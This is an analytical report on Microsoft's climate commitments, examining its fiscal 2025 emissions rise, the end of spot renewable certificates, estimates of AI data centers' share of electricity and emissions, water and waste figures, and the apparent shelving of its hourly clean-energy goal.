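The comparison gives a sense of the company's priorities, but it is easy to misuse. The fund is only one part of what Microsoft spends on climate. It leaves out the long-term power contracts, which are probably worth far more, as well as carbon removal and any extra cost of greener buildings. The equipment budget isn't all for AI either. Nor does the size of an investment determine its effect, because a small stake can bring in other money. Microsoft led private investment in a clean-energy facility for Southeast Asia that has since attracted $230 million, more than 100 times the company's first contribution. (This also means that the contribution was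 less than $2.3 million, and some of the other investors might have come anyway.)

A fairer complaint is that Microsoft has moved slowly. Smith promised in 2020 that it would spend $1 billion in four years, but after six years it had allocated about four-fifths of that. Its equipment spending shows that it can move quickly when it wants to, although finding good climate start-ups may be harder than buying chips.

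### Cuts in other people's emissions

Smith and Nakagawa also hope that AI will help the climate directly. They wrote that it can bring "broad societal, economic, and environmental benefits", and the 2026 report has several examples. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Washington used machine learning to design a cement containing algae that cuts global warming potential by 21%. The company is also using AI in work on nuclear licensing and materials for fusion reactors.

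If a cement like that replaced even a small share of the world's supply, the savings could exceed Microsoft's whole footprint, since concrete accounts for about 8% of global carbon dioxide emissions. The possibility deserves to be taken seriously, but turning a formula into a product takes much more work. The example also has little bearing on the data centers now under construction, because designing one material is a narrow problem that probably needs a tiny fraction of the computing power Microsoft is adding for chatbots, coding agents and office software.

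The company would also have to count the ways its technology raises emissions. In an opinion piece for Fortune (2024), a former employee wrote that one deal with ExxonMobil could cause emissions more than 600% above the carbon removal Microsoft committed to in 2020. The percentage is so high partly because the removal program had barely begun that year. The writer also makes a more telling claim, that in internal discussions, improving exploration was considered the most significant use of generative AI for oil and gas. In the model by Alpine and Chepeliev that Roberts discusses, AI's help to fossil fuels can outweigh its help to renewables.

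That model is uncertain, as Roberts's objections suggest, and AI could still reduce emissions overall. Such a reduction would not help Microsoft keep its promise, because the emissions a customer saves are recorded in the customer's accounts. For the same reason, Microsoft leaves its oil customers' extra emissions out of the 2030 calculation. It could reasonably count both the savings and the extra emissions or leave out both, and the rules it chose in 2020 leave out both.

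### The promise to communities

In January 2026, Microsoft announced its Community-First AI Infrastructure plan, initially for the United States. Smith and Nakagawa gave it a central place in their July foreword. It has four parts, as Microsoft lists them:

- The company will work with local authorities so that its data centers don't raise other customers' electricity prices.
- It will minimize water use and replenish water in priority regions.
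- It will invest in local hiring and training.
- It will contribute to the local tax base and to long-term community projects.

Part of Microsoft's answer is a real concession. Sina reports that the company will stop asking for property tax reductions where it builds and will cover its data centers' power costs itself. This plan addresses the second heading of the workers' letter, on protections for communities, better than anything else the company has offered.

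The commitment on electricity has much less to do with the third heading, because none of its four parts limits carbon. Microsoft could pay the full cost of a new gas plant, keep every neighbor's bill unchanged and still meet the commitment. Stand.earth similarly complained that the company's announcement did not mention renewables. The group's petition seeks local, round-the-clock renewable power, and the group also asked for open consultation and the same terms for communities that already have data centers.

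Microsoft has partly met its critics' demands for openness. With its 2026 report, the company published figures on data center energy and water use by metropolitan area for the first time. They are less detailed than the site-by-site figures ClimateAction.Tech wants, but residents can now see roughly how much power and water the local data centers use.

### Water and waste

The workers also asked Microsoft to recommit to its water and waste goals, and the company's best answer is on water. In fiscal 2025, for the first time, it replenished more water than it withdrew, even though comparing replenishment with withdrawals is a stricter test than the one it used before. The figures below, from Microsoft, are in megaliters (millions of liters).

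| Fiscal year | Withdrawn | Consumed | Replenished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6,794 | 3,990 | 302 |
| 2023 | 9,666 | 5,818 | 2,746 |
| 2024 | 11,589 | 6,693 | 6,656 |
| 2025 | 13,266 | 8,170 | 14,279 |

Replenishment more than doubled in the last year, but it exceeds withdrawals by only 8%. Withdrawals have nearly doubled since 2020 and grew by 14% in fiscal 2025. Another year at that rate would take them to about 15,200 megaliters, more than Microsoft replenished last year, so it has to keep adding projects just to match its withdrawals.

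The two columns also measure different things, because a withdrawal happens at a particular place, while replenishment is the estimated benefit of projects that may be in another watershed. Smith and Nakagawa acknowledged that "replenishing global volumes is not enough" and promised to concentrate on the places where the company operates. Local replenishment is the right test for somewhere like Person County, and a global surplus can't show whether Microsoft passes it. The withdrawal figures also appear to leave out water used by the power plants that supply the data centers.

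Better data center design should slow the growth in water use. Microsoft expects a closed-loop liquid cooling system it introduced in 2024 to save more than 125 million liters of water a year at each data center that uses it. Water use per unit of energy at the sites it owns has fallen 25% since 2022, against a target of 40% by 2030, but water withdrawals rose by more than half over the same three years.

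The waste record has a similar pattern. In fiscal 2025 Microsoft reused or recycled 92% of its retired servers and components and kept 90.5% of its construction and demolition waste out of landfills and incinerators, beating its targets for both. But the operational waste it sends to disposal has roughly doubled since 2020. The operational target is also a rate, so Microsoft could meet it in 2030 and still throw away more than it did when it made the pledge.

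## How much of the rise in emissions comes from AI data centers

Microsoft attributed the 25% rise in its emissions in fiscal 2025 to building more data centers and no longer buying spot certificates. It didn't say how much each contributed, as ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals* pointed out, but its fact sheet has enough detail to work out most of the breakdown. Data centers account for nearly all of the increase. AI's share is much harder to establish, with rough estimates ranging from about a third to four-fifths of the growth since fiscal 2022.

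### Emissions since 2020

The figures below come from Microsoft and follow its own criteria. Emissions are in millions of tonnes, with Scope 2 calculated with the market-based method, and electricity is in millions of megawatt-hours.

| Fiscal year | Scope 1 | Scope 2 | Capital goods | Rest of Scope 3 | Total | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.12 | 0.46 | 3.43 | 8.87 | 12.88 | 10.8 |
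| 2021 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 4.09 | 9.13 | 13.77 | 13.6 |
| 2022 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 4.79 | 8.42 | 13.64 | 18.2 |
| 2023 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 5.99 | 9.58 | 16.11 | 23.6 |
| 2024 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 6.29 | 9.52 | 16.21 | 29.8 |
| 2025 | 0.17 | 2.71 | 9.04 | 8.37 | 20.29 | 37.0 |

Total emissions rose by 57.5% in five years, and more than half of that increase came in the last of those years. Capital goods account for about three-quarters of the five-year rise, and Scope 2 for most of the remainder. The rest of Scope 3, which includes consoles, freight, travel and everyday purchases, is slightly lower than in 2020.

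The fiscal 2025 total is a little higher under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's rules, at 21.1 million tonnes. S&P Global's analysis, *Microsoft opens new windows into renewable investment, doubling down on decarbonization* (2026), uses Protocol totals, so it puts the year's rise at more than 26%.

Microsoft's gross emissions were 20 million tonnes, before any carbon removal. Using a model, the company estimated that they would have been 34 million tonnes without its four climate measures. Quartz (2026) wrongly reported the 34 million as gross emissions and the 20 million as what remained after carbon removal credits.

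### Why the 2025 report gave a rise of only 23.4%

A year earlier, Microsoft had reported a 23.4% rise since 2020 and attributed it to "growth-related factors such as AI and cloud expansion". That figure is much lower mainly because it covers emissions only through June 2024, before the year with the largest increase.

Microsoft has also revised its emissions figures for earlier years. In its earlier fact sheet, Microsoft (2025) reported 12.04 million tonnes for fiscal 2020 and 14.86 million for fiscal 2024. The 2026 sheet lists 12.88 million and 16.21 million for the same years, which raises the four-year increase from 23.4% to 25.9%. The largest revision for fiscal 2024 was to purchased goods and services, which rose by 0.55 million tonnes. Microsoft attributes the changes to newer data from suppliers, the Activision purchase and several new methods, including a more detailed model of freight.

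These revisions can mislead anyone who follows the headline figures. BusinessGreen's *Microsoft launches initiative to counter 30 per cent rise in Scope 3* reported a 29.1% rise since 2020, based on the accounts for fiscal 2023. The next year's headline figure was 23.4%, so it looked as though emissions had fallen. In the restated series, the increase since 2020 is 25.1% for fiscal 2023, 25.9% for 2024 and 57.5% for 2025, which means emissions were almost flat in fiscal 2024 and jumped the year after.

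The campaign against Microsoft also uses some old figures. The customers' letter from ClimateAction.Tech combines the new 57% figure with fiscal 2024 figures for energy use and the three scopes. By fiscal 2025, energy use was up 232%, Scope 3 had dropped to 86% of total emissions, and Scope 1 and 2 emissions had reached five times their 2020 level. The signers therefore credited Microsoft with a 30% cut in Scope 1 and 2 emissions that no longer appeared in its latest figures.

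### What made up the last year's rise

Emissions rose by 4.08 million tonnes between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. The fact sheet allows this breakdown:

| Source of the change | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Capital goods | +2.75 |
| Scope 2 | +2.45 |
| Fuel- and energy-related activities | +0.37 |
| Scope 1, inbound freight, commuting and waste | +0.21 |
| Use of sold products | −1.14 |
| Purchased goods and services | −0.48 |
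| Business travel and deliveries to customers | −0.08 |
| Total | +4.08 |

Capital goods and Scope 2 together added 5.2 million tonnes, while everything else fell by about 1.1 million. The third line covers grid losses and the extraction and transport of the fuel that power plants burn, so it tends to rise and fall with Scope 2.

The first three lines make up 96% of the gross increase, and all three depend heavily on data centers. They also include some offices and campuses, which Microsoft does not report separately, but office work can't have changed enough in one year to explain much of the increase.

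Asia accounts for 1.82 million tonnes of the 2.45 million increase in Scope 2 emissions, and Europe, the Middle East and Africa for another 0.60 million. North America contributed nothing to the increase, although Microsoft used more than half of its electricity there, 20.9 million megawatt-hours. The company reported market-based emissions of just 1,232 tonnes for the region.

North America also accounted for 60% of the year's growth in electricity use. The reported rise in Scope 2 emissions therefore shows where Microsoft did not have enough clean-power contracts once the spot certificates were gone, and gives very little information about where it added computing power.

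### Capital goods

Capital goods are now the largest item in Microsoft's emissions accounts, at 45% of the total. Emissions from them grew by 17% to 25% a year up to fiscal 2023, by only 5% in fiscal 2024, and by 44% the following year.

The size of that jump depends partly on an accounting rule. A company reports all the emissions from making a server or a building in the year it buys the asset, whereas its financial accounts spread the cost over the asset's life. A construction boom therefore raises reported emissions immediately. If Microsoft built less, emissions in this category would fall quickly, but the finished data centers would continue to use electricity for decades.

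Higher prices may also account for some of the increase, because Microsoft models the emissions from its servers but estimates much of the rest from what it spends. If contractors raise their prices, the estimate goes up even if they build no more than before. Microsoft acknowledges this problem in its notes on purchased services, a category for which it has begun to replace spending with physical measures such as hours worked. It has not published a split between servers and buildings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 2.75 million tonnes was estimated from spending.

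Even so, only a very large price effect could account for a 44% rise. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on data center infrastructure in fiscal 2025, according to Trellis' *Microsoft pivots as AI makes emissions cuts harder* (2025), and building on that scale takes a great deal of steel, concrete and silicon.

Construction has sped up since the accounts closed. S&P Global reports that Microsoft expects capital spending of about $175 billion in 2026 and more in 2027, and that Nadella spoke of 31 new data centers in the last quarter of fiscal 2026. Emissions may not grow as fast as spending, because AI chips are very expensive for their weight, and a dollar spent on them probably causes fewer emissions than a dollar spent on concrete. Still, a fall in emissions in the next accounts would be surprising.

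### The end of spot certificates

Nakagawa announced the decision on 13 February 2025, in a blog post marking five years since the climate pledges. Microsoft would stop buying "non-additional" certificates from existing plants and put the money into long-term power contracts, carbon removal and new technology. Trellis quotes her as saying the company should focus on measures that "truly move the needle". She would not disclose how much money the change would free up. Google had made a similar change the previous summer, when it stopped claiming that its operations were carbon neutral.

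Critics had attacked these certificates for years because they let a company report lower emissions without leading to any new construction. Day describes them as controversial among environmentalists for this reason, and S&P Global notes that critics have long called the practice "greenwashing".

Microsoft had relied heavily on spot certificates. Long-term contracts and the renewable share of local grids covered 59% of its electricity use in fiscal 2023 and 78% in fiscal 2024. Spot certificates must have covered most or all of the rest, because the company reported very low Scope 2 emissions in both years. Microsoft's 2025 report listed them among the reasons that its Scope 1 and 2 emissions had fallen by 30% over four years. Its location-based Scope 2 emissions more than doubled over the same period.

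The change made Microsoft's emissions reporting more honest but its headline figure much worse. Microsoft could have kept buying the certificates, which are usually cheap, and reported growth of about 10%, so it deserves some credit for stopping. Comparing companies by their reported totals can mislead, since a competitor that still buys spot certificates can look cleaner while using the same power.

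The credit is limited in two ways. Microsoft did not restate earlier years to remove the old certificates, so its reported emissions for fiscal 2020 to 2024 are still lower because of them and cannot be compared directly with later figures. The company is also inconsistent about how final the decision is. In the July foreword, Smith and Nakagawa wrote of "pausing" the use of certificates, while the Microsoft fact sheet describes the program as discontinued. If Microsoft returned to spot certificates, most of the 2.7 million tonnes would be removed from its reported Scope 2 emissions without any change at a power plant.

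### Three measures of the rise

Reasonable estimates of how fast emissions grew, excluding the effect of the certificates, differ fairly widely. The table shows total emissions in millions of tonnes.

| Measure | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 | Rise in the year | Rise since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 16.21 | 20.29 | 25% | 58% |
| Scope 2 held at its fiscal 2024 level | 16.21 | 17.84 | 10% | 39% |
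| Location-based Scope 2 | 25.91 | 29.61 | 14% | 77% |

The second row approximates what Microsoft would have reported if it had kept buying certificates. It is a rough lower bound, because holding Scope 2 constant excludes both the effect of the accounting change and the emissions from a year's growth in electricity use.

It is possible to check this by applying the new rule to both years instead. If spot certificates covered at least 22% of the electricity Microsoft used in fiscal 2024, that was about 6.6 million megawatt-hours. At the average emissions rate of the grids it used that year, they hid

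6.6 million MWh × 0.33 tonnes per MWh ≈ 2.2 million tonnes

Adding these to the fiscal 2024 total brings it to 18.4 million, and the rise to fiscal 2025 is again about 10%. The true rise could be smaller, since many of the certificates probably covered sites in Asia, where grids are dirtier than Microsoft's average. Under consistent rules, Microsoft's market-based emissions grew far less than the headline figure, partly because it signed so many long-term contracts.

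The location-based measure ignores certificates and contracts, so the February 2025 decision can't distort it. It shows a rise of 3.7 million tonnes, close to the headline rise of 4.08 million. The percentage rise is smaller than the headline percentage mostly because the starting total is much larger.

Microsoft's location-based Scope 2 emissions rose by 2.1 million tonnes as the company drew more power from grids that burn coal and gas. A change in accounting revealed a rise of roughly the same size in the reported figure. S&P Global calls the Scope 2 jump "largely the result of a shift in carbon accounting and procurement strategy", which is true of the reported figure but not of the location-based rise.

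The reported total is the right one for judging the 2030 pledge, because Microsoft defined the pledge that way. The location-based total is a better measure of how the company's growth has affected emissions. It has risen 77% since 2020, considerably more than the reported total.

### The credit for consoles

Microsoft also lowered its reported emissions by counting renewable electricity it had bought to cover people's use of Xbox consoles and Surface computers. By the company's own criteria, that use caused about 1.85 million tonnes of emissions in fiscal 2025, which the renewable electricity reduced to 0.83 million on paper. Without this credit of 1.02 million tonnes, the year's rise would have been 31%.

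Microsoft took such a credit in fiscal 2022, of 0.87 million tonnes, but not in fiscal 2023 or 2024. This change explains about a third of the apparent jump in emissions in fiscal 2023.

The fact sheet does not explain why the credit came back. Microsoft may have had more certificates from its North American contracts than it needed for its own sites. It generally matches certificates to electricity use within the same market, so it could not have used a surplus there to cover data centers in Asia, but it could have applied it to American consoles. The company discloses the credit in a footnote, and the emissions before the credit have fallen too, by a third since 2020. Taking the credit out of the location-based measure as well would raise its increase to 18% for the year and 83% since 2020.

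### How much of it is AI

Microsoft does not separate AI from its other cloud work in its accounts. The two are sometimes hard to separate, since the same data center may run a chatbot, a bank's payment system and an office program with AI features built in. A rough division should be possible, but the company hasn't published one.

Electricity use is the obvious place to look. It rose from 10.8 million megawatt-hours in fiscal 2020 to 37.0 million in fiscal 2025, and it would be easy to assume that AI was responsible. The annual growth rates suggest more caution:

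| Fiscal year | Growth in electricity use | Increase (million MWh) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 26% | 2.9 |
| 2022 | 33% | 4.5 |
| 2023 | 30% | 5.4 |
| 2024 | 27% | 6.3 |
| 2025 | 24% | 7.2 |

The fastest growth came in fiscal 2022, which ended five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the AI boom. Growth has slowed a little in percentage terms since then, although each year's absolute increase has been larger than the last.

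If Microsoft's ordinary cloud business had kept growing at its average rate for the two years before the boom, it would have used 39.7 million megawatt-hours by fiscal 2025. That is more than the company's actual total, so AI would seem to have added nothing. If ordinary cloud use had instead stopped growing in 2022, AI would account for the whole increase since then, 18.9 million megawatt-hours. Both assumptions are extreme. The first is unlikely because a business rarely keeps growing at 30% a year as it gets larger, and Microsoft was installing AI servers in large numbers. The second ignores the fact that cloud computing was still expanding in those years.

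Emissions from capital goods fit the AI explanation better. They rose 44% while Microsoft was building for AI at full speed, and the earlier trend would not have predicted the jump. An AI buildout should raise these emissions first, because a company has to build and equip a data center before it can run one.

Cloud companies had long treated the power use of individual sites as a trade secret, according to the newsletter Data Center Richness, but new figures break down Microsoft's use by metropolitan area. The company's own data centers used 15.9 million megawatt-hours in fiscal 2025, a third of it in two clusters, Boydton and Des Moines. That total is only 43% of Microsoft's electricity use. Most of the rest probably goes to data centers it leases, and S&P Global notes that leasing is a growing part of its strategy.

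In Asia, the listed sites account for only about 13% of the electricity Microsoft used, so the rise in Scope 2 emissions there seems to come largely from leased buildings, where tenants may find it harder to arrange clean power. That supports Stand.earth's demand that any electricity standard cover rented space. The figures don't include what any of the sites were computing, and because this is the first year Microsoft has published them, there is no trend to compare with the growth of AI.

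### An estimate from the number of chips

Outside estimates start from the number of AI chips Microsoft has. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI, ranks Microsoft among the four largest owners of AI computing power at the end of 2025. *The Guardian* reported in August 2026, citing internal documents, that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI chips installed by the middle of that year. Microsoft rejected the newspaper's estimates as inaccurate, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth*, but does not publish its own count.

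The reported number can still give an idea of the scale, with some assumptions:

1. If the number of chips doubled every year, Microsoft had about 780,000 halfway through fiscal 2025.
2. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip at the time, is rated at about 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to allow for the rest of the server, networking, cooling and other equipment. That gives about 1.4 gigawatts in all.
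3. Running flat out for a year, these chips would use about 12 million megawatt-hours. At 60% of full power they would use about 7 million.

By this estimate, AI used between a fifth and a third of Microsoft's electricity in fiscal 2025. If it used very little in fiscal 2022, it accounts for between 38% and 63% of the growth in electricity use since then.

AI's share of the rise in emissions can be estimated in the same way, using the location-based total, which rose by 9.9 million tonnes between fiscal 2022 and fiscal 2025. At the average emissions rate for Microsoft's grids, AI's 7 to 12 million megawatt-hours of electricity caused roughly 2.3 to 3.9 million tonnes. Capital goods add 1.2 million tonnes for AI if ordinary construction continued to grow at its earlier pace of 18% a year, or 4.3 million if it stayed at its fiscal 2022 level. Electricity and capital goods together come to between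 3.5 and about 8 million tonnes, or from a third to four-fifths of the rise.

The range is wide, and the inputs could be wrong in either direction. With half as many chips, the low estimate would fall to about a quarter. The share of installed capacity actually in use is also uncertain. Our World in Data finds that estimates of global data center power differ widely, partly because they are sensitive to assumptions about that share.

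Microsoft's Scope 2 emissions include those from the electricity that outside developers use to train and run their models on Azure. When an AI developer rents computing power from a cloud provider, the electricity counts toward the provider's Scope 2. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* likewise attributes the chips to the provider.

AI was probably not the first reason Microsoft fell behind on its climate pledges. Its emissions in fiscal 2023 were already 25% above their 2020 level, and the AI boom was only seven months old when that year ended. Microsoft had planned to cut Scope 3 emissions by more than half, but it was behind before most of its AI data centers existed. The workers' account that Microsoft gave up its climate promises for AI fits the 44% jump in capital goods well, but it leaves out this earlier failure.

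Microsoft could narrow the range considerably, because it knows which of its servers contain AI chips and can measure the power they draw. ClimateAction.Tech's signers have asked it to publish such figures.

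## Whether Microsoft's electricity is as clean as it says

Microsoft says it matched 100% of its electricity use in fiscal 2025 with renewable energy. For the same year, it reports 2.7 million tonnes of emissions from purchased electricity under market-based accounting, which treats renewable power as zero-emission. Both figures can be right because the 100% is a global annual total, while market-based accounting matches contracts to electricity used in the same market. Neither figure shows which power plants were running when the data centers were using electricity.

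### What the 100% counts

Microsoft's *Data Fact Sheet* (2026) calls the measure "direct renewable electricity". The company adds up the power it generates on its own sites, the power it buys through long-term contracts and the renewable share of ordinary grid power, then divides the sum by its total electricity use. Deloitte's limited review covered the resulting figure but tested it against criteria that Microsoft wrote.

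Contracts and on-site generation supplied 34.5 million of the 37.0 million megawatt-hours, or 93%. The other 7% came from the grid's own wind, solar and hydropower, which Microsoft describes as outside its "control or influence". Microsoft claims this share only in regions where a utility or government retires certificates on behalf of all customers, or where nobody issues certificates or makes competing claims. These limits reduce double counting, but the power isn't additional, because Microsoft would have received it just by paying its electricity bill.

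Criticizing this part of the claim does little to weaken Microsoft's case. The company would still be at 93% without the grid's share, and it defined its target as covering the "carbon-emitting" electricity it uses, which allows for grid power that is already clean.

Microsoft has increased the renewable power it gets through contracts. In fiscal 2024, direct renewable electricity covered 78% of its use, or about 23.3 million megawatt-hours, including the grid's share. A year later, contracts and on-site generation supplied 11 million megawatt-hours more than that, even without the grid's share. Microsoft also matched all its electricity use in fiscal 2022, 2023 and 2024, but it used spot certificates to do so. Fiscal 2025 was the first year it reached 100% without them.

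Staying there will be hard, even if developers finish all 40 gigawatts in Microsoft's agreements. If the full portfolio produced as much per gigawatt as the 19 gigawatts now running, it would supply about 73 million megawatt-hours a year, roughly twice what Microsoft used in fiscal 2025. If Microsoft's use kept growing at last year's rate of 24%, it would reach that level in a little over three years. The supply estimate is probably somewhat low, since some of the 19 gigawatts started up during or after the fiscal year.

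### Why 2.7 million tonnes remain

A company can match all of its electricity use with clean power purchases and still cause emissions, as in this invented example of a company with data centers in two markets. Figures are in megawatt-hours unless marked otherwise.

| | Market A | Market B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Renewable power under contract | 150 | 30 | 180 |
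| Renewable share of other grid power | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Counted toward the annual target | 150 | 50 | 200 (100%) |
| Use without a contract in its own market | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Market-based emissions at 0.6 tonnes per MWh | 0 | 42 tonnes | 42 tonnes |

The company buys 50 megawatt-hours more than it needs in Market A. The surplus counts toward the global percentage, but it can't cancel emissions in Market B. The grid's renewable share doesn't cancel them either, because the average rate of 0.6 tonnes already includes it.

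Microsoft's figures appear to follow the same pattern. Its contracts covered 2.5 million megawatt-hours less than its total use. If that shortfall had caused all 2.7 million tonnes of emissions, each megawatt-hour would have produced about 1.1 tonnes, more than a typical coal plant emits. Microsoft must therefore have used well over 2.5 million megawatt-hours in places where no contract covered its use.

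### The result by region

The last column of the regional figures gives market-based emissions as a percentage of location-based emissions, which is a rough guide to how much of each region's electricity was not covered by a contract.

| Region | Electricity (million MWh) | Location-based (million tonnes) | Market-based (million tonnes) | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 5.5 | 3.14 | 2.05 | 65% |
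| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 10.0 | 2.54 | 0.62 | 25% |
| Latin America | 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 42% |
| North America | 20.9 | 6.27 | 0.001 | 0.02% |
| Total | 37.0 | 12.03 | 2.71 | 23% |

Microsoft's sites in Asia used 15% of its electricity and produced 76% of its market-based Scope 2 emissions. If the sites there not covered by contracts were on grids with average emissions for the region, they used about 3.6 million megawatt-hours. Adding the other regions brings the total to perhaps 5 or 6 million, though Europe's share is hard to estimate because Microsoft applies higher residual factors there. Since Microsoft's contracts fell only 2.5 million megawatt-hours short of its worldwide use, around 3 million megawatt-hours of contracted power probably counted toward the 100% without covering any use in the market where Microsoft bought it.

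That is about 8% of its electricity. The surplus may still have reduced emissions, because a wind farm can displace gas whether or not its buyer has a data center nearby. But emissions from Asian grids averaged 0.57 tonnes for each megawatt-hour Microsoft used, nearly twice the North American rate of 0.30. Three million megawatt-hours of contracts in the right Asian markets would have cut the company's reported emissions by about 1.7 million tonnes.

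Nakagawa defended the end of spot certificates by saying that long-term contracts expand clean power "on the grids that we need it to be in", as quoted in Axios' *Microsoft's AI boom collides with its climate goals* (2026). By Microsoft's own accounts, it has done this least in Asia. The company can fairly point to local obstacles. Its 2026 report lists transmission, grid connections, market transparency and access to carbon-free power as lobbying priorities in the region. Those obstacles help explain the gap, though Microsoft knew of them when it decided to expand there.

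North America has the opposite pattern. Microsoft's electricity use there produced 6.27 million tonnes of emissions by the location-based method and 1,232 tonnes by the market-based method. The smaller figure depends on treating the whole United States as one market, as companies generally do when they match certificates to their electricity use. A solar farm in Texas can therefore cover a data center in Virginia, although the two states are on separate grids and very little power can flow between them. According to S&P Global, about a quarter of Microsoft's US solar capacity is in Texas. Stand.earth says most of the company's data centers are in states where fossil fuels generate at least half of the electricity.

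A market-based figure near zero is therefore good evidence that Microsoft has bought a lot of renewable power in North America, but weak evidence of how clean its data centers' power is, because that depends on both where and at what time of day they use it.

### A day of solar power

Suppose a data center draws a steady 100 megawatts and its owner buys exactly as much solar power over the day as the site uses. The table treats the solar farm's output as constant within each period and gives all amounts in megawatt-hours.

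| Time | Data center use | Solar output | Use covered at the time | Drawn from the grid | Solar surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 6 am | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 6 am to 9 am | 300 | 360 | 300 | 0 | 60 |
| 9 am to 3 pm | 600 | 1,680 | 600 | 0 | 1,080 |
| 3 pm to 6 pm | 300 | 360 | 300 | 0 | 60 |
| 6 pm to midnight | 600 | 0 | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Whole day | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,200 |

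The data center counts as 100% renewable under annual matching but 50% under hourly matching, because half of its electricity use came while the solar farm was producing nothing.

How much this matters for the climate depends on what the surplus displaces. Suppose gas plants emitting 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour supply the site at night, adding 480 tonnes. If the midday surplus lets the same kind of plant shut down, it saves 480 tonnes, and the purchase offsets all of the data center's emissions. If the region already has so much solar that half of the surplus only displaces power from other solar farms, the saving falls to 240 tonnes and the other 240 remain. Annual matching works best on a grid with little solar, and less well as more companies buy the same cheap midday power.

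On a sunny day, a battery that held 1,200 megawatt-hours could close the gap by supplying the site through twelve hours of darkness. The owner would need some extra solar power to make up for losses in charging. If solar output fell to a fifth of normal for three cloudy days in a row, the site would be 5,760 megawatt-hours short, nearly five times what that battery could hold. The additional storage needed to cover that shortfall would go unused for most of the year.

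Buyers usually avoid this by combining solar with wind, which often blows at night, and with plants that run at any hour. Microsoft still has more than twice as much solar as wind in the United States, according to S&P Global, not counting its large framework agreement with the developer Brookfield. It has also agreed to buy power for 20 years from the Crane Clean Energy Center, an 835-megawatt nuclear reactor in Pennsylvania that was formerly part of Three Mile Island. If it runs 90% of the time, the reactor would produce about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year, day and night. All of that power could count toward an hourly goal for carbon-free power, but it would not count toward the renewable percentage because Microsoft's definition of renewable energy excludes nuclear power.

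AI jobs could instead move to wherever clean power is available at the time. Microsoft researchers are studying this approach, which would use small, modular data centers built beside wind and solar farms, but the work is still at the simulation stage. The approach seems better suited to training a model, which can be paused, than to answering a user who is waiting.

### The 2030 goal for every hour

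In 2021, Microsoft set an hourly clean-electricity goal for 2030 and called it "100/100/0". *Microsoft May Shelve 2030 Clean Energy Target Amid AI Power Consumption Growth* explains that the name means 100% of the company's electricity, 100% of the time, from zero-carbon sources. The power had to come from the same regional grids as the data centers using it.

The goal was stricter than annual matching about when and where electricity was generated, but it allowed more technologies. Besides renewables, Microsoft's definition of carbon-free electricity includes nuclear power, fossil fuel plants that capture all their carbon, and storage charged with clean power, although some press reports describe the goal as a promise of round-the-clock renewable energy. Meeting it with wind, solar and batteries alone would cost far more.

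Google also has an hour-by-hour goal for 2030 (Plautz, 2026, *The data center clean energy debate gets granular*). In 2023, Google and Microsoft joined the Seattle start-up LevelTen Energy and two clean energy companies in creating a marketplace for buyers of round-the-clock power, according to GeekWire.

The hourly goal is separate from the pledge to be carbon negative. Under current accounting rules, Microsoft could miss the hourly goal entirely and still report Scope 2 emissions near zero. According to published accounts of the November letter, the hourly goal is also not among the three that employees asked the company to recommit to. But it is Microsoft's only climate promise that would have stopped the company from covering a data center's night-time gas power with solar certificates from another state.

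### What happened to it in 2026

On 6 May 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported that the company was considering delaying or abandoning its hourly goal. Unnamed people with knowledge of the discussions said that the cost of the data centers, and the energy they need, was changing views on whether climate commitments from before the AI era were feasible. They also said that the talks were continuing and that Microsoft had made no final decision, which some later coverage left out.

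A Microsoft spokesperson replied that the company was still looking for opportunities to maintain its annual goal but did not comment on the hourly one, according to *Microsoft May Abandon Its Clean Energy Powered Data Centre Targets* (Marsh and Ford, 2026). In a statement to GeekWire, Nakagawa restated the company's commitment to be carbon negative, water positive and zero waste, and also left out the hourly goal. She said that any adjustments would be "part of our disciplined approach — not a change in our long-term ambition".

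On 15 June, Paullin (2026) treated the matter as more or less settled, at least in the headline, *Microsoft's Clean Energy Reversal Collides with Virginia's Climate Goals*. Microsoft had not confirmed a reversal, and in July Day wrote only that executives had "weighed shelving" the target.

The company published its sustainability report the same month. The report's foreword, energy pages and summary of progress celebrate annual matching but do not mention the hourly goal. Microsoft does not appear to have announced a decision since.

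Microsoft has not broken its promise on the hourly goal, because the deadline is more than three years away and the company has not publicly withdrawn the goal. But it passed up at least three chances to confirm the goal, which a company that still meant to meet it could have done in one sentence. Microsoft's leaders most likely doubted they could meet the goal and wanted to keep their options open. They could also have been planning to revise the date or the wording, which would be a smaller retreat.

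Microsoft has continued to sign the kind of contract an hourly goal would require. GeekWire reports an agreement with the utility We Energies for 1.2 gigawatts of solar and battery projects in Wisconsin, due to start in December 2028. Projects like these would continue if Microsoft abandoned the goal, but the company would have one less reason to choose them when a solar farm without batteries is cheaper or a gas plant is ready sooner.

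### Virginia

Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, is one place where the hourly goal would make a difference. The data centers Microsoft owns there, in Boydton, Ashburn and Manassas, used 3.98 million megawatt-hours of electricity in fiscal 2025, a quarter of the total for all the data centers it owns. That figure excludes any buildings it leases in the state.

At the average emissions rate for Microsoft's North American operations, those three locations caused about 1.2 million tonnes of emissions, though Virginia's own rate may be somewhat different. Under market-based accounting, their emissions can be no more than 1,232 tonnes, because that is Microsoft's total for all of North America.

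Data centers run around the clock, so the three sites drew an average of about 455 megawatts. Powering them from batteries for one twelve-hour night would take about 5,500 megawatt-hours of storage. The Crane reactor would be more practical. Pennsylvania and most of Virginia are on the same regional grid, and the reactor's 835 megawatts is well above the sites' average demand. Microsoft could count that match toward an hourly goal. Under an annual renewable goal alone, the reactor doesn't count, and Texas solar counts as much as a local renewable plant.

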